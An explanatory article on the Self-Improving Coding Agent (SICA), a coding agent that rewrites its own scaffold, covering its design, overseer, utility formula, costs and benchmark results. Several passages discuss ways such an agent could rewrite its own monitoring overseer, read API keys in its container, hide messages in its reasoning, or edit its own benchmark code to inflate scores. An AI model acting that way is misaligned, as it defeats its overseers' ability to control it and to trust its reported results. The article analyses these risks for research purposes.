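# The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA): how it edits its own code and what its results show

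## What SICA is and what its authors claim

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is a program that uses a large language model to write and repair software, including its own source code. After each edit, the new version attempts a fixed set of programming tasks, and the best version so far makes the next edit. These edits change the code around the language model but not the model itself. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) report that SICA's success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a random sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

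SICA is an example of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains make it better at producing its next gains. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to 1966 writings by Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. It remained mostly theoretical for decades. SICA is small enough to run, and it keeps a log of its changes short enough for a person to read in full.

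### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training. The models inside SICA are frozen, meaning their weights stay the same throughout an experiment. SICA's authors call these models through paid interfaces (APIs) and don't train any models themselves.

A model can't open a file or run a program on its own. The scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model, carries out actions based on the model's output and returns the results to it. A prompt is the text that the scaffold sends to the model. A tool is a function, such as "open this file", that the scaffold runs whenever the model's output contains a request for it in an agreed format. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

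Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone enters 29 February. A coding agent's scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to search the code for the function that reads dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request to open one file. In later calls it outputs an edit that replaces a fixed 28-day February with a check for leap years, and then a command to run the program's tests. One test fails because the new check counts 1900 as a leap year. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, the model outputs a corrected edit, the tests pass, and the model ends the run.

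Much of this depends on the scaffold. If the only editing tool overwrites whole files, a one-line fix in a 3,000-line file requires 3,000 lines of output, any of which could introduce a new mistake. With a tool that replaces a single line, the same frozen model will probably fix more bugs for less money. An agent can therefore improve without any change to its model, and many of SICA's edits to itself were changes to its tools for editing files and finding code.

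### One program in place of two

A model that can edit code can also edit an agent's code. This creates two roles, a target agent that does the benchmark tasks and a meta-agent that edits the target agent to improve it.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used a meta-agent that was separate from the agents it wrote. The meta-agent ran on GPT-4 and wrote new agents one at a time inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines. For each agent, it described an idea, wrote it as a Python function, and checked twice that the design was new. The researchers' program then scored the agent on validation questions, let the meta-agent try up to five times to fix errors, and stored the agent with its score in an archive that the meta-agent could consult before writing the next one.

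The results are good evidence that a scaffold matters. On a set of mathematics questions in several languages, the weaker model GPT-3.5 scored 28.0% when the scaffold merely prompted it to reason step by step, and 39.0% in the best agent that people had designed. In the best agent from the search it scored 53.4%, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way. The weights of GPT-3.5 were the same in all three cases. (GPT-4 wrote the winning agent, so part of the gain may be a stronger model's know-how, set down in code for a weaker one.)

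After 30 rounds the archive held better agents, but the meta-agent writing them was still the same program, with more examples to read. Hu and colleagues noted this limitation and proposed three extensions, all of which SICA implements: improving the meta-agent too, scoring agents on cost and speed as well as accuracy, and letting the meta-agent read detailed logs of earlier runs.

In SICA the meta-agent and the target agent are the same program, so the agent rewrites itself, whereas *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* uses a fixed meta-agent to write other agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later paper on agents that improve their own scaffolds, outlines SICA's loop. The agent attempts the benchmarks, and the best version becomes the meta-agent. One sub-agent (an agent that another agent calls like a tool) then studies the archive and proposes a change, another writes the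 code, and a separate check follows.

Merging the roles means that one improvement might help with both. A better tool for editing files should help SICA fix bugs in other people's software and make the next change to its own. That holds only to the extent that the two jobs require the same skills. Fixing a date function in a calendar is a narrow task with a right answer, and an agent could get better at such tasks without getting better at working out from a pile of logs what an agent lacks.

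Zelikman and colleagues had already run into this problem, in a much smaller system. The central piece of STOP is an "improver", a short program that takes a scoring function u, a piece of code s and a language model L, and returns code s′ that should score higher:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can serve as its own input. In round t the current improver rewrites itself:

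Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here û is the average score an improver reaches on a set of ordinary tasks. Zelikman and colleagues' intuition is that an improver that does well on those tasks will also be good at improving improvers, but they warn that a better improver for the tasks need not be better at optimizing itself. SICA relies on the same intuition but applies it to a far larger program.

STOP's main test task was to recover a hidden rule from strings of bits, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on fresh examples rose over the first few rounds of self-editing. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, it fell. Self-editing seems to help only when the model is already good enough at writing code, and to do harm otherwise. One improver from the GPT-4 runs was also tested on new problems without further changes. Compared with the original improver, it raised the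 score from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. STOP worked on small algorithmic tasks like these, whereas SICA edits a whole coding agent and takes its tasks from real software projects.

*Gödel Agent* (2024), by Yin and colleagues, is closer to SICA. Its name recalls the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 theoretical design for a program that makes provable improvements to itself, but *Gödel Agent* does not require proofs. While it is running, it inspects the variables in its own memory, and the language model writes new code that replaces parts of the program, a technique called monkey patching. SICA instead edits files on disk and starts the result as a new program, which leaves a complete copy of every version to test and compare. SICA scores each version mainly on coding, whereas *Gödel Agent*, according to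 the SICA paper, was never tested on a coding benchmark.

SICA's authors believe that theirs is the first full coding agent to improve itself in this way. The claim depends largely on the word "full", because self-editing was not new in 2025. STOP was rewriting its own code in 2023, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* calls *Gödel Agent* the first self-referential agent framework built on a language model and inspired by the Gödel machine. SICA applied the idea on a larger scale, to a general coding agent with file tools, a command line and sub-agents. The agent works on its own code base much as it would work on anyone else's.

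### The benchmarks and the headline result

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. It was a standard benchmark for coding agents in 2025, though its standing has since fallen. OpenAI released it in 2024, after human developers had checked the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. Each task is based on a reported bug or missing feature that a programmer later addressed. The agent receives the project's complete code (the repository) as it stood before the fix, along with the text of the report (the issue), and has to change the code to resolve the problem.

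Hidden tests then check the agent's work. Some of them failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent has solved the reported problem. Others passed both before and after the fix, and they show whether the agent has broken something else. The agent can't see any of these tests while it works, and it gets credit only if they all pass. Most of the repositories are large, so an agent can fail before it gets to the hard thinking, because it never finds the right file or its edit goes wrong.

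LiveCodeBench's main tasks are programming contest problems. Each has a description of about a page, and the answer is one self-contained program that must give the right output on hidden inputs. The benchmark's makers record when each problem first appeared, so testers can pick problems too recent to have been in a model's training data. The tasks involve no big code base to search and little code to edit, so a better search tool should help much less than on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing results on the two benchmarks therefore helps distinguish improved tools from improved reasoning.

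In the main result, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or from eight or nine tasks solved to 26 or 27. Robeyns and colleagues drew the tasks at random and used the same ones for every version. They also report gains on LiveCodeBench and on synthetic benchmarks they generated for agent work.

Robeyns and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. In the workshop abstract, they offer SICA as a reference framework for people who want to train language models further in tool use. This is a modest claim that would hold even if self-editing added little. In the preprint, they call the method a data-efficient way of learning, in which a model reflects and edits code without changing its weights. That claim is right only if the gains accumulate from one version to the next.

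The preprint appeared on 21 April 2025. A second version, on 16 May, added a section on limitations and the cost of the API calls. Robeyns and colleagues also presented the paper orally at "Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision", a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR's *Contributed talks 4x* (2025) lists it as one of four such talks. Workshop papers usually go through lighter review than main conference papers, so the selection suggests that specialists were interested in the work but does little to verify its numbers.

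### What a judge has to settle

Did the scores rise at all? A jump from 17% to 53% is large, but 50 tasks are few, and a language model can solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. Aitchison knows this problem well. ML Anthology's *Aitchison, Laurence*, a list of his publications, includes a position paper from the same year called *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematics behind the usual error bars.)

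A higher score also has to last, because the best score among many versions of a program is partly luck. The gain is probably real if later versions keep the higher score, but if they score lower again, the peak was partly noise.

SICA's score could go up because its tools waste fewer attempts, because its prompts and sub-agents get better reasoning out of the same model, or because a faster agent finishes more tasks within the time limit. Each explanation would lead to different expectations about other tasks and other models.

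SICA's gains may not depend on the agent editing itself. A fixed meta-agent with the same model, archive and number of attempts might have found much the same improvements. One way to test this would be to compare SICA with a run in which the hand-written starting agent makes every edit, however good the later versions become. If SICA did no better than that run, its gains would still be real gains from automated design, but letting improved versions make the edits would have contributed nothing.

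## Setting up the starting agent

SICA's first version must already be able to edit a large Python project without breaking it, because that project is its own code. Robeyns and colleagues wrote this agent, iteration 0, by hand. Each later version keeps the parts of the starting agent's code that earlier versions didn't change.

The code that the agent will edit is in one folder. The copy of the project's README file on Ecosyste.ms' catalog page, *self_improving_coding_agent*, lists subfolders for the agents, tools, benchmarks, oversight and web page. To install SICA, a user needs an API key from at least one model provider. The user then builds a Docker image, a packaged environment for the agent to run in, and installs a list of Python libraries. A configuration file sets which language model is used for each job.

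### The tools and what is missing

The starting agent has nine tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Open file | Adds a file's contents to the text that the model receives |
| Close file | Takes them out again |
| Overwrite file | Replaces a whole file with new text |
| Shell command | Runs a command as if someone had typed it at a terminal |
| Calculator | Does simple arithmetic |
| Submit answer | Hands in the final answer to a benchmark task |
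| Return result | Sends a sub-agent's result back to its caller |
| Exit early | Breaks off a sub-agent's run before the work is finished |
| Archive analysis | Produces summary statistics on earlier versions |

None of these tools can change just part of a file. The starting agent also has no tool for finding where a function is defined or which other files use it, which most code editors can do with a click.

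Standard shell commands such as `sed` and `grep` fill some of the gap by replacing a line or searching a project, and some coding agents use nothing else. SWE-bench, for example, compares language models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with a command line and no special tools. But shell edits are easy to get wrong. A `sed` command with a slightly wrong pattern may change nothing, or change ten lines instead of one, without an error message.

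Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried several editing methods in its own scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main model in SICA. The most reliable was a tool that replaces one piece of text with another only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Suppose the calendar program from earlier has the line `days = 28` in two places. The tool rejects the edit and returns an error, and the model can try again with the line above included in the old text. SICA's starting agent has no such tool, so part of its later gain may come simply from adding an obviously missing tool.

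### The main agent and its sub-agents

Every task goes first to a main agent, which can look at files and directories but has no tools for doing the work itself. It is prompted to act only as a router and coordinator. It splits up the task, picks a sub-agent and gives that sub-agent text instructions. The sub-agent works alone and returns text.

The starting agent has three sub-agents. The coding sub-agent has the longest prompt, which sets out a procedure that begins with exploring the project and reading its documentation. The sub-agent may then test a design on a toy example before it makes the smallest change that works, runs the whole program and cleans up. The problem-solving sub-agent has a shorter procedure of finding the simplest workable solution and checking it against the original question. The reasoning sub-agent receives one particular problem to think through, with the original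 request as background. The coding sub-agent can call it too when stuck on an algorithm or mathematics.

Most of the agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2). The reasoning sub-agent uses o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers.

Robeyns and colleagues published the log of a run on a mathematics problem that shows how the parts fit together. The reasoning sub-agent proposed a method in 12 seconds, and the problem-solving sub-agent used it to work out an answer with the calculator. The main agent then had the coding sub-agent write a script to check that answer. The script had a bug, which the coding sub-agent fixed with help from a reasoning call of its own, and the corrected script gave a different answer. The main agent put both answers to the reasoning sub-agent, which preferred the script's, and submitted that one. All this took a little over two minutes and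 cost $0.71. (The log probably comes from a later version, because the coding sub-agent also started a language server, a code-navigation program that the starting agent lacks.)

This division of labor lets SICA work through a benchmark without a person to guide it. It also saves context, the text that a model receives at each call. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, and providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Improving its own code can take SICA about an hour, and the search results, file contents and error messages from that work would overwhelm a single agent. When a sub-agent finishes, the scaffold discards its context and keeps only the result. In the mathematics run, the coding sub-agent processed about 208,000 tokens, but the main agent received only the result.

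However, the result may leave out something that matters later. A second sub-agent sent to continue the job receives only the information the main agent passes on, so it may repeat work the first has already done.

### What the model receives at each call

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to send everything relevant each time. SICA's scaffold arranges the text in three parts, always in the same order:

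1. The system prompt describes the agent's role, its tools and sub-agents, and how to end the run.
2. The core prompt contains the problem, the contents of any open files and a map of the working directory.
3. The assistant messages are a running record of the model's reasoning, its calls to tools and sub-agents, their results, and any messages from the overseer.

The first two parts change little during a run, and the third grows only at its end. This makes the agent cheaper and faster to run, because a provider can store its intermediate work on the beginning of a text (in a KV cache) and reuse it in the next call if that beginning is exactly the same. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* lists prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of $3 per million tokens of ordinary input, $3.75 for input stored for the first time and $0.30 for input read back from the cache. If 20 calls in a row begin with the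 same 50,000 tokens, those tokens cost $3.00 without the cache and about $0.47 with it. In 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* still lists a 90% discount for most Claude models and a larger one for two of the newest.

Even a small change near the start of the text breaks the match, and the provider has to reprocess everything after it. This is a problem for a coding agent because the core prompt contains the open files, which the agent keeps editing. SICA therefore leaves the old copy of the file in place and adds a diff, a short record of the lines removed and added, at the end of the text. The model then has to combine the old copy with the diffs to work out what the file now contains. Once enough diffs have accumulated, the scaffold updates the copy in the core prompt, even though the provider must then reprocess everything after it.

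The starting agent got about a third of its tokens from the cache on average. Robeyns and colleagues left SICA to write better caching schemes.

### How text becomes an action

The model requests a tool in XML, a format that labels each piece of text with a tag before and after it. One pair of tags encloses the whole request and marks it as a tool call. Inside that pair, the tool's name and arguments each have their own tags.

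The scaffold registers that closing tag as a stop token, so the provider halts the model's output when the tag appears. Otherwise, the model could keep writing and make up a result for a tool that hasn't run yet. The scaffold then looks up the tool by name and runs it with the given arguments. Calls to sub-agents work the same way.

Robeyns and colleagues chose XML over the more common JSON because these calls contain code. JSON encloses text in quotation marks, so any quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash before it, and each line break must be written as `\n`. A 3,000-line file would need thousands of these changes, and one mistake could make the call invalid. SICA's format accepts the file as it is, which matters most for an agent whose only editing tool outputs whole files.

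Many providers offer their own systems for tool calls, but SICA reads tool calls from the model's plain text for flexibility. This makes it easier to swap one company's model for another's. But it doesn't guarantee well-formed requests, so a weaker model might waste calls on broken ones.

### The overseer

An agent that works unattended for an hour can get stuck retrying the same failed installation, or start working on a problem nobody asked it to solve. SICA checks for this with an overseer, a separate model call that the scaffold repeats throughout the run while the agents keep working.

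The overseer receives the tree of agents and sub-agents and a timed record of their messages, tool calls and results. It can therefore detect when one sub-agent is repeating another's work, which neither could detect from its own context. It then fills in a fixed form covering whether the agents are making progress, whether any of them is looping, whether to send a message or cancel an agent, when to check again, and any notes for the next check.

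The overseer's prompt requires at least one warning before a cancellation, and the warning appears in the agent's own running record. If the overseer does cancel a sub-agent, it must also send the calling agent the reason. In one example from the paper, a coding sub-agent kept looping as it tried to install a program, even after a warning. The overseer canceled it and suggested that the caller start another with clearer instructions. Under the prompt, the overseer should cancel sparingly, because a replacement often has to start from the beginning.

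One rule in the prompt applies only when SICA is editing itself. The running program is still the old version, even after the agent has changed the files on disk. If the agent adds an editing tool and then tries to call it, the call fails because the old version doesn't have that tool. The overseer must immediately tell the agent to start the new version as a separate program or test the tool with a script.

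The overseer is useful for keeping a run on track but weaker as a safety measure. It is a language model and can misjudge what it reads. SICA is also allowed to rewrite the overseer's code, so an edit could weaken it, by accident or otherwise, although none of the 14 changes that Robeyns and colleagues list from their main run altered the overseer.

### The container and the web page

An agent with shell access can delete files. According to the README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, users should therefore always run SICA inside a Docker container. Because the container has its own file system, a mistaken delete command destroys the container's files rather than the user's.

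The container provides only "some isolation", in the README's words. The agent needs internet access to reach its models, and an optional service also lets it visit web pages. The user's API keys are available inside the container, where a shell command could presumably read them. The container protects well against accidents, but an agent that tried to misuse the keys or the network would still have access to both.

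A local web page displays the tree of agents as it grows during a run. People can click on any event for details, read the overseer's messages and collapse sub-agents. Robeyns and colleagues treat this visibility as a main safeguard and say they watched the system at every step. They argue that hiding messages in written reasoning would be difficult, though not impossible, for a model whose weights don't change. They think watching would clearly not be enough if a system also changed its model's weights. They also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, which a new version would have to pass before it could edit the next one, but their first set of benchmarks measured only capabilities.

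### Sophisticated or minimal

The paper says that SICA began as a "sophisticated coding agent". The README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, calls this starting agent a "minimal agent that can just about perform the meta-improvement task", meaning the task of editing its own code. One of the paper's figure captions refers to the minimal code needed to begin self-improvement, which is closer to the README's description.

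It is fair to call the starting agent's organization "sophisticated" and its coding tools "minimal". SICA starts with a coordinator, three specialists, an overseer, a scheme for saving on cached text and a live display, all designed by people, while mini-SWE-agent has a single loop and a command line. According to the README, SICA's starting agent lacks efficient file editing, code-navigation aids and advanced reasoning structures, but has the building blocks to develop them.

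The two descriptions are compatible if an agent needs this much organization just to start an hour of unattended work on a large code base. But "minimal" could suggest that SICA built itself up from almost nothing, when it started with hand-designed coordination and gaps in its toolbox. The 17% starting score therefore belongs to a well-organized agent with poor editing tools, and doesn't show how well the best hand-written agent would have scored.

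## Running one improvement step

With the starting agent in place, a user chooses which benchmarks to include and types `python runner.py` to start the loop. In plain pseudocode, the loop that Robeyns and colleagues describe is:

```
agent[0] = the hand-written starting agent

for i = 0, 1, 2, ..., n - 1:
    run agent[i] on all the benchmark problems
    store its code, results and logs in the archive
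    best = the stored agent with the highest utility
    agent[i + 1] = what best produces when it edits
                   a copy of its own code, with the
                   archive to read

return agent[n]
```

The main run had 15 improvement steps (n = 15). Utility is a single number that combines an agent's test scores, cost and speed.

The best agent so far writes the next version by editing its own code. Suppose iteration 12 has the highest utility so far and writes iteration 13, which is worse. Iteration 12 then starts again from its own code and writes iteration 14. Iteration 14 contains none of iteration 13's changes unless iteration 12 finds the idea in the archive and tries it again. Versions are therefore numbered in the order SICA wrote them, and a version may not include the changes made just before it.

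The pseudocode returns the last agent even if an earlier one was better, and it never tests that last agent. Robeyns and colleagues report scores for iteration 15, so they must have run the tests once more at the end. The best version to use is the one with the highest utility.

### Testing a version and storing the results

In the main run, every version attempted problems from four benchmarks: the SWE-bench subset, a random sample of 50 LiveCodeBench problems, and two synthetic benchmarks that Robeyns and colleagues prompted SICA to build.

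The first synthetic benchmark tests file editing. Its tasks come from substantial edits between consecutive saved versions of the projects behind SWE-bench. The agent gets the earlier version and has to edit a file to match the later one, and its score depends on how close it comes. The benchmark mostly measures whether the agent can make a given change cleanly, since the agent doesn't have to find a bug or design a fix.

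The second tests code navigation. The agent sees where a Python project uses a named item, such as a function, and must give the file, line and column of its definition. Scores stayed between 31% and 43% throughout the run. Robeyns and colleagues blame poor data, because some definitions are in outside libraries that the test environment doesn't contain.

These two benchmarks are probably the closest to SICA's work on itself, which also involves finding the right place in a Python project and changing it without breaking anything. Neither tests whether an agent can decide what to change.

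The program cancels an attempt at a problem if it runs longer than 300 seconds. This limit doesn't apply when SICA edits itself.

The archive has a folder for each version. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, each folder contains the version's code, its result on every problem, summary figures, detailed traces of its attempts and the logs of its self-editing, so the next agent can see which problems a version failed and what it was doing at the time. The code also includes a short description of the agent and a change log. SICA updates both after an edit, so each version has notes on what its predecessors tried.

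### Choosing the version that makes the next edit

The utility formula uses a score between 0 and 1, the cost of the model calls in dollars, and the time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The "min" terms cap the penalties, so a problem that costs $15 gets the same cost penalty as one that costs $10. If an attempt times out, the program halves the attempt's utility, which leaves some credit for work done before the cutoff.

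An agent that solved everything instantly and for free would have a utility of 1. An agent that gave up on every problem at once would still get 0.5, because it would use no money or time. Solving a problem in 299 seconds for $10 is also worth about 0.5. The formula therefore rewards an agent for not wasting effort on problems it can't solve, but none of SICA's versions gave up on every problem at once, since they all averaged more than 100 seconds a problem.

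Cutting either the average cost by $1 per problem or the average time by 30 seconds adds 0.025 to the utility, as much as raising the average score by 5 percentage points. If the four benchmarks count equally, raising the average that much would take a 20-point rise on SWE-bench with the other three unchanged.

The averages that Robeyns and colleagues published are enough for an approximate reconstruction of each version's utility. For iteration 0, the four scores were 0.82 on file editing, 0.35 on navigation, 0.17 on SWE-bench and 0.65 on LiveCodeBench. The average problem cost $1.91 and took 130.2 seconds. With equal weights for the benchmarks and no allowance for timeouts, the calculation is:

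- Score: 0.5 × 0.4975 = 0.249
- Cost: 0.25 × (1 − 0.191) = 0.202
- Time: 0.25 × (1 − 0.434) = 0.142
- Utility: 0.249 + 0.202 + 0.142 = 0.593

The same calculation for the last four versions gives:

| Iteration | SWE-bench subset | Average of the four scores | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Approximate utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 49.8% | $1.91 | 130.2 s | 0.593 |
| 12 | 44% | 59.3% | $1.58 | 103.9 s | 0.670 |
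| 13 | 27% | 53.5% | $1.66 | 113.3 s | 0.632 |
| 14 | 53% | 62.0% | $2.20 | 117.1 s | 0.657 |
| 15 | 51% | 63.3% | $1.70 | 114.5 s | 0.678 |

Iteration 14 has the best SWE-bench score of the run, the 53% in the paper's abstract. On these figures, though, iteration 12 would have written iteration 15. It scored nine points lower on SWE-bench, but its average problem cost 62 cents less and took 13 seconds less, which more than made up for its lower benchmark scores. The two iterations' combined scores differ by only 0.013, and a different pattern of timeouts could reverse their order.

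In the reconstruction of the whole run, just seven agents (iterations 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12) made all 15 edits. The exact list is uncertain because some of the margins are even smaller than the one between 12 and 14. It is much more certain that SICA often went back to an older version.

This assumes that an agent with high utility is also good at editing SICA, which the formula doesn't measure. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between such agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement.

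### One step from start to finish

The chosen agent gets an open-ended instruction. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) quotes the objective from the released code: "Your singular task is to make the coding agent system better at writing code". The prompt also suggests some directions, but the agent has to work out what is wrong with the current version and what to do about it.

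Robeyns and colleagues published the log of one such step, which took 617.5 seconds. The main agent began by calling an archive explorer, a sub-agent with tools for comparing versions. The explorer compared earlier iterations and looked up the problems an agent had done best and worst on. It then read the documentation and the description of the current version. After two calls to the reasoning sub-agent, it returned a recommendation to the main agent. This part took 89 seconds and cost $1.21, plus the cost of the reasoning calls.

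The recommendation was to build a component called DiffSummarizer. The log contains no description of it, but SICA adds a diff to the model's context after each file edit, so a tool that shortens diffs would presumably save tokens.

The main agent passed the job to a coding sub-agent called a software developer. The sub-agent read the documentation and the existing code for handling diffs, wrote the new component and ran some tests of its own. One of the tests was faulty, so it corrected the test, ran the tests again, and updated the description and the change log. It made 21 tool calls in 331 seconds, processed about 1.4 million tokens and cost $4.34.

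Several of those calls used a tool named `diff_patch_edit`, which the starting agent doesn't have. The agent in the log was therefore a later version, apparently using a tool from an earlier improvement step to carry out this one. SICA is designed to let earlier improvements help with later ones in this way. The size of the benefit here is unknown because there is no log of the starting agent attempting the same change.

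The main agent then called a second developer to check the work independently. This developer set up a test directory and tried to run the new agent as a separate program. The first attempt hit an error, and another command failed after 120 seconds, about a fifth of the step's running time. The developer then wrote a script that tested DiffSummarizer alone. The script worked, and the main agent submitted the result.

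The second check confirmed that the new component worked, but the log has no record of the complete new agent finishing a task. A change can pass a test like this and still make the agent worse, for instance if the model rarely uses the new tool or uses it at the wrong moment. The next round of benchmarks is the first real test of the whole agent.

Robeyns and colleagues list 14 changes for the main run, and none of them is called DiffSummarizer, so the log may come from another run.

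The released code also contains a review stage that the paper doesn't mention. According to Roesner and Kohno, three language-model reviewers with different prompts judge every proposed change before SICA implements it, and the proposal may change as a result. In their runs with the model Qwen3.5-397B, the reviewers' objections were about complexity and testing.

The published log shows no such committee. Roesner and Kohno used the 23 April 2025 version of the code, from two days after the preprint appeared, so Robeyns and colleagues may have added the stage after their main run, or they may have left it out of their description. If the main run did use a committee, SICA could have dropped or simplified some weak proposals before testing, and part of its success would be due to a filter that people designed.

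### The cost of a step, and of a bad idea

The costs in the published log add up to about $6.30, more than two thirds of it for the first developer. Robeyns and colleagues put the cost of the whole 15-iteration run at about $7,000. That is about $440 for each of the 16 versions, or roughly 70 times the cost of the logged edit. The average problem cost about $2, so $440 would pay for a little over 200 attempts. The comparison is rough because other edits took much longer than ten minutes, but nearly all the money seems to go to testing whether a change helped.

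The loop runs each new version on the full set of problems, even if the idea behind it is poor, with no quick first round to reject obvious failures. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the more general problem that testing every possible change can use up the budget before a system has explored the useful ones.

SICA proposed many poor changes. Robeyns and colleagues say that a key difficulty was getting the agent to propose changes that were new, feasible and interesting. They describe some of the bad proposals as showing poor "taste". Each bad proposal led to a long edit and then an even more expensive set of tests.

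According to the rough utility reconstruction, eight of the 15 steps produced a version with a lower utility than the best one before it. At $440 a version, about half the budget went on agents that SICA wouldn't have chosen to make the next edit. Some of them may have contained good ideas but had bad luck in testing. The archive keeps their results for later agents to study, though those agents don't always draw the right lesson from a failure.

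The archive may be part of the problem. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas heavily influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. For example, an agent might keep suggesting ways to cache open files. Runs that started with a poor idea also tended to produce poorer suggestions later. This is probably because the agent starts each step by reading a change log of earlier ideas, and a language model that has just read several entries about caching is more likely to suggest caching again.

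The first three changes in the main run also shared a theme, file editing. That was a good place to start, because the initial agent could only overwrite whole files. Another run could begin with caching and spend its first thousand dollars or more on it. The README lists reducing the variation between runs as future work, citing the influence of early features. Until someone does that, one run is a poor guide to what the next would produce.

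The review committee could make this worse. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* warns that a judge that keeps favoring familiar edits can suppress the unusual ones an archive is supposed to preserve. A reviewer who prefers simple changes might reject a sixth caching feature, but also an ambitious change that would have taken the run in a new direction.

Roesner and Kohno found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wasn't powerful enough to carry out SICA's improvement step. They suggest that SICA's open-ended prompt gave the model too little help in avoiding degenerate edits. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine, another agent that edits its own code, has a detailed prompt that lists specific pitfalls.

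### What the agent can and cannot edit

SICA edits a folder called `base_agent`. In the main run, it mostly changed its tools. In Roesner and Kohno's runs, it added instructions to the coding sub-agent's prompt.

The README's file list on Ecosyste.ms shows `runner.py`, the program that runs the loop, outside that folder, along with the benchmark data, the stored results and the container's setup files. The rule for picking the best version is presumably in `runner.py`, in which case SICA can't change that rule by editing its own code. But the folder layout alone doesn't protect these files, because an agent with a command line can change any file that its container lets it write to.

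The folder SICA can edit includes the configuration file that sets the language model for each job. SICA could in principle raise its score by switching to a stronger model, and the gain would then have little to do with its scaffold. The list of changes from the main run includes no such switch.

The other is the code that defines the benchmarks. It is in `base_agent/src/benchmarks`, next to SICA's tools, where the agent can edit it. Robeyns and colleagues put it there because they want agents to write more of their own benchmarks, and SICA had already built two.

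The risk is that an agent could make its own tests easier. For example, iteration 5 could change the file-editing benchmark to accept a looser match. If the runner then tests iteration 5 with that changed benchmark, the score goes up even though the agent is no better at editing. The change has no effect if the runner always uses the original copy. The folder layout does not show which copy the runner uses.

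*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out that when a system's internal objective changes between versions, a higher score may reflect the new criterion as well as a better agent. Comparing the versions then requires a common test. None of the 14 listed changes mentions the benchmarks, so a changed criterion probably didn't distort the main run. Anyone repeating the experiment could rule this out by moving the benchmark code out of `base_agent` and scoring every version with the same copy.

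## Checking the rise from 17% to 53% and which gains lasted

The headline figures are the scores of two versions, iterations 0 and 14. Robeyns and colleagues published scores for all 16:

| Iteration | File editing | Code navigation | SWE-bench subset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 35% | 17% | 65% |
| 1 | 87% | 32% | 14% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 31% | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 33% | 22% | 64% |
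| 4 | 88% | 31% | 38% | 54% |
| 5 | 89% | 31% | 30% | 59% |
| 6 | 96% | 31% | 37% | 64% |
| 7 | 92% | 35% | 33% | 58% |
| 8 | 93% | 33% | 27% | 64% |
| 9 | 88% | 40% | 47% | 61% |
| 10 | 87% | 41% | 46% | 66% |
| 11 | 89% | 43% | 44% | 70% |
| 12 | 91% | 38% | 44% | 64% |
| 13 | 86% | 40% | 27% | 61% |
| 14 | 94% | 34% | 53% | 67% |
| 15 | 91% | 40% | 51% | 71% |

The table is best read down a column, because scores in different columns measure different things. The 82% on file editing measures how closely the edited files match their targets, while the 17% on the SWE-bench subset is roughly the share of bugs fixed. Also, the agent in each row isn't always a modified version of the one in the row above.

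Each score apparently comes from a single test, and a second test of the same version would probably give a slightly different number. The paper's table has no error bars, although its graph of a separate run on mathematics and science questions does.

### Three levels

The SWE-bench scores don't climb steadily. They stay low for four versions, jump, drift for a while, and jump again. The average is 17.5% for iterations 0 to 3, 33% for iterations 4 to 8, and about 45% for iterations 9 to 15. (The second jump coincides with a new tool for finding definitions in code.)

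The 53% in the abstract is the highest of the 16 readings. A typical late version scores about 45%, or 47.5% excluding the bad reading at iteration 13. The rise between typical early and late scores is therefore 27 to 30 points instead of 36. Iterations 1 to 3 scored 14%, 17% and 22%, so the 17% at iteration 0 doesn't look like an unlucky low score that exaggerated the rise.

Picking out these three levels after seeing all the scores makes the steps look tidier than they are, but noise alone is a poor explanation for them. None of the first four versions scored above 22%, and none of the other 12 scored below 27%. If all 16 versions were equally good, the four lowest scores would belong to the first four versions about once in 1,820 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because nobody chose the cutoff of four in advance.

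According to the approximate utilities worked out earlier, iteration 15 descended from iterations 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12. From iteration 0 to iteration 15, this line scored 17%, 14%, 22%, 37%, 47%, 46%, 44% and 51%. This series is much smoother than the full column and doesn't include the two readings of 27%. Part of the smoothness comes from selection, because a version with a lucky score was more likely to become a parent. Still, each child was tested afresh, and the children mostly kept their parents' gains.

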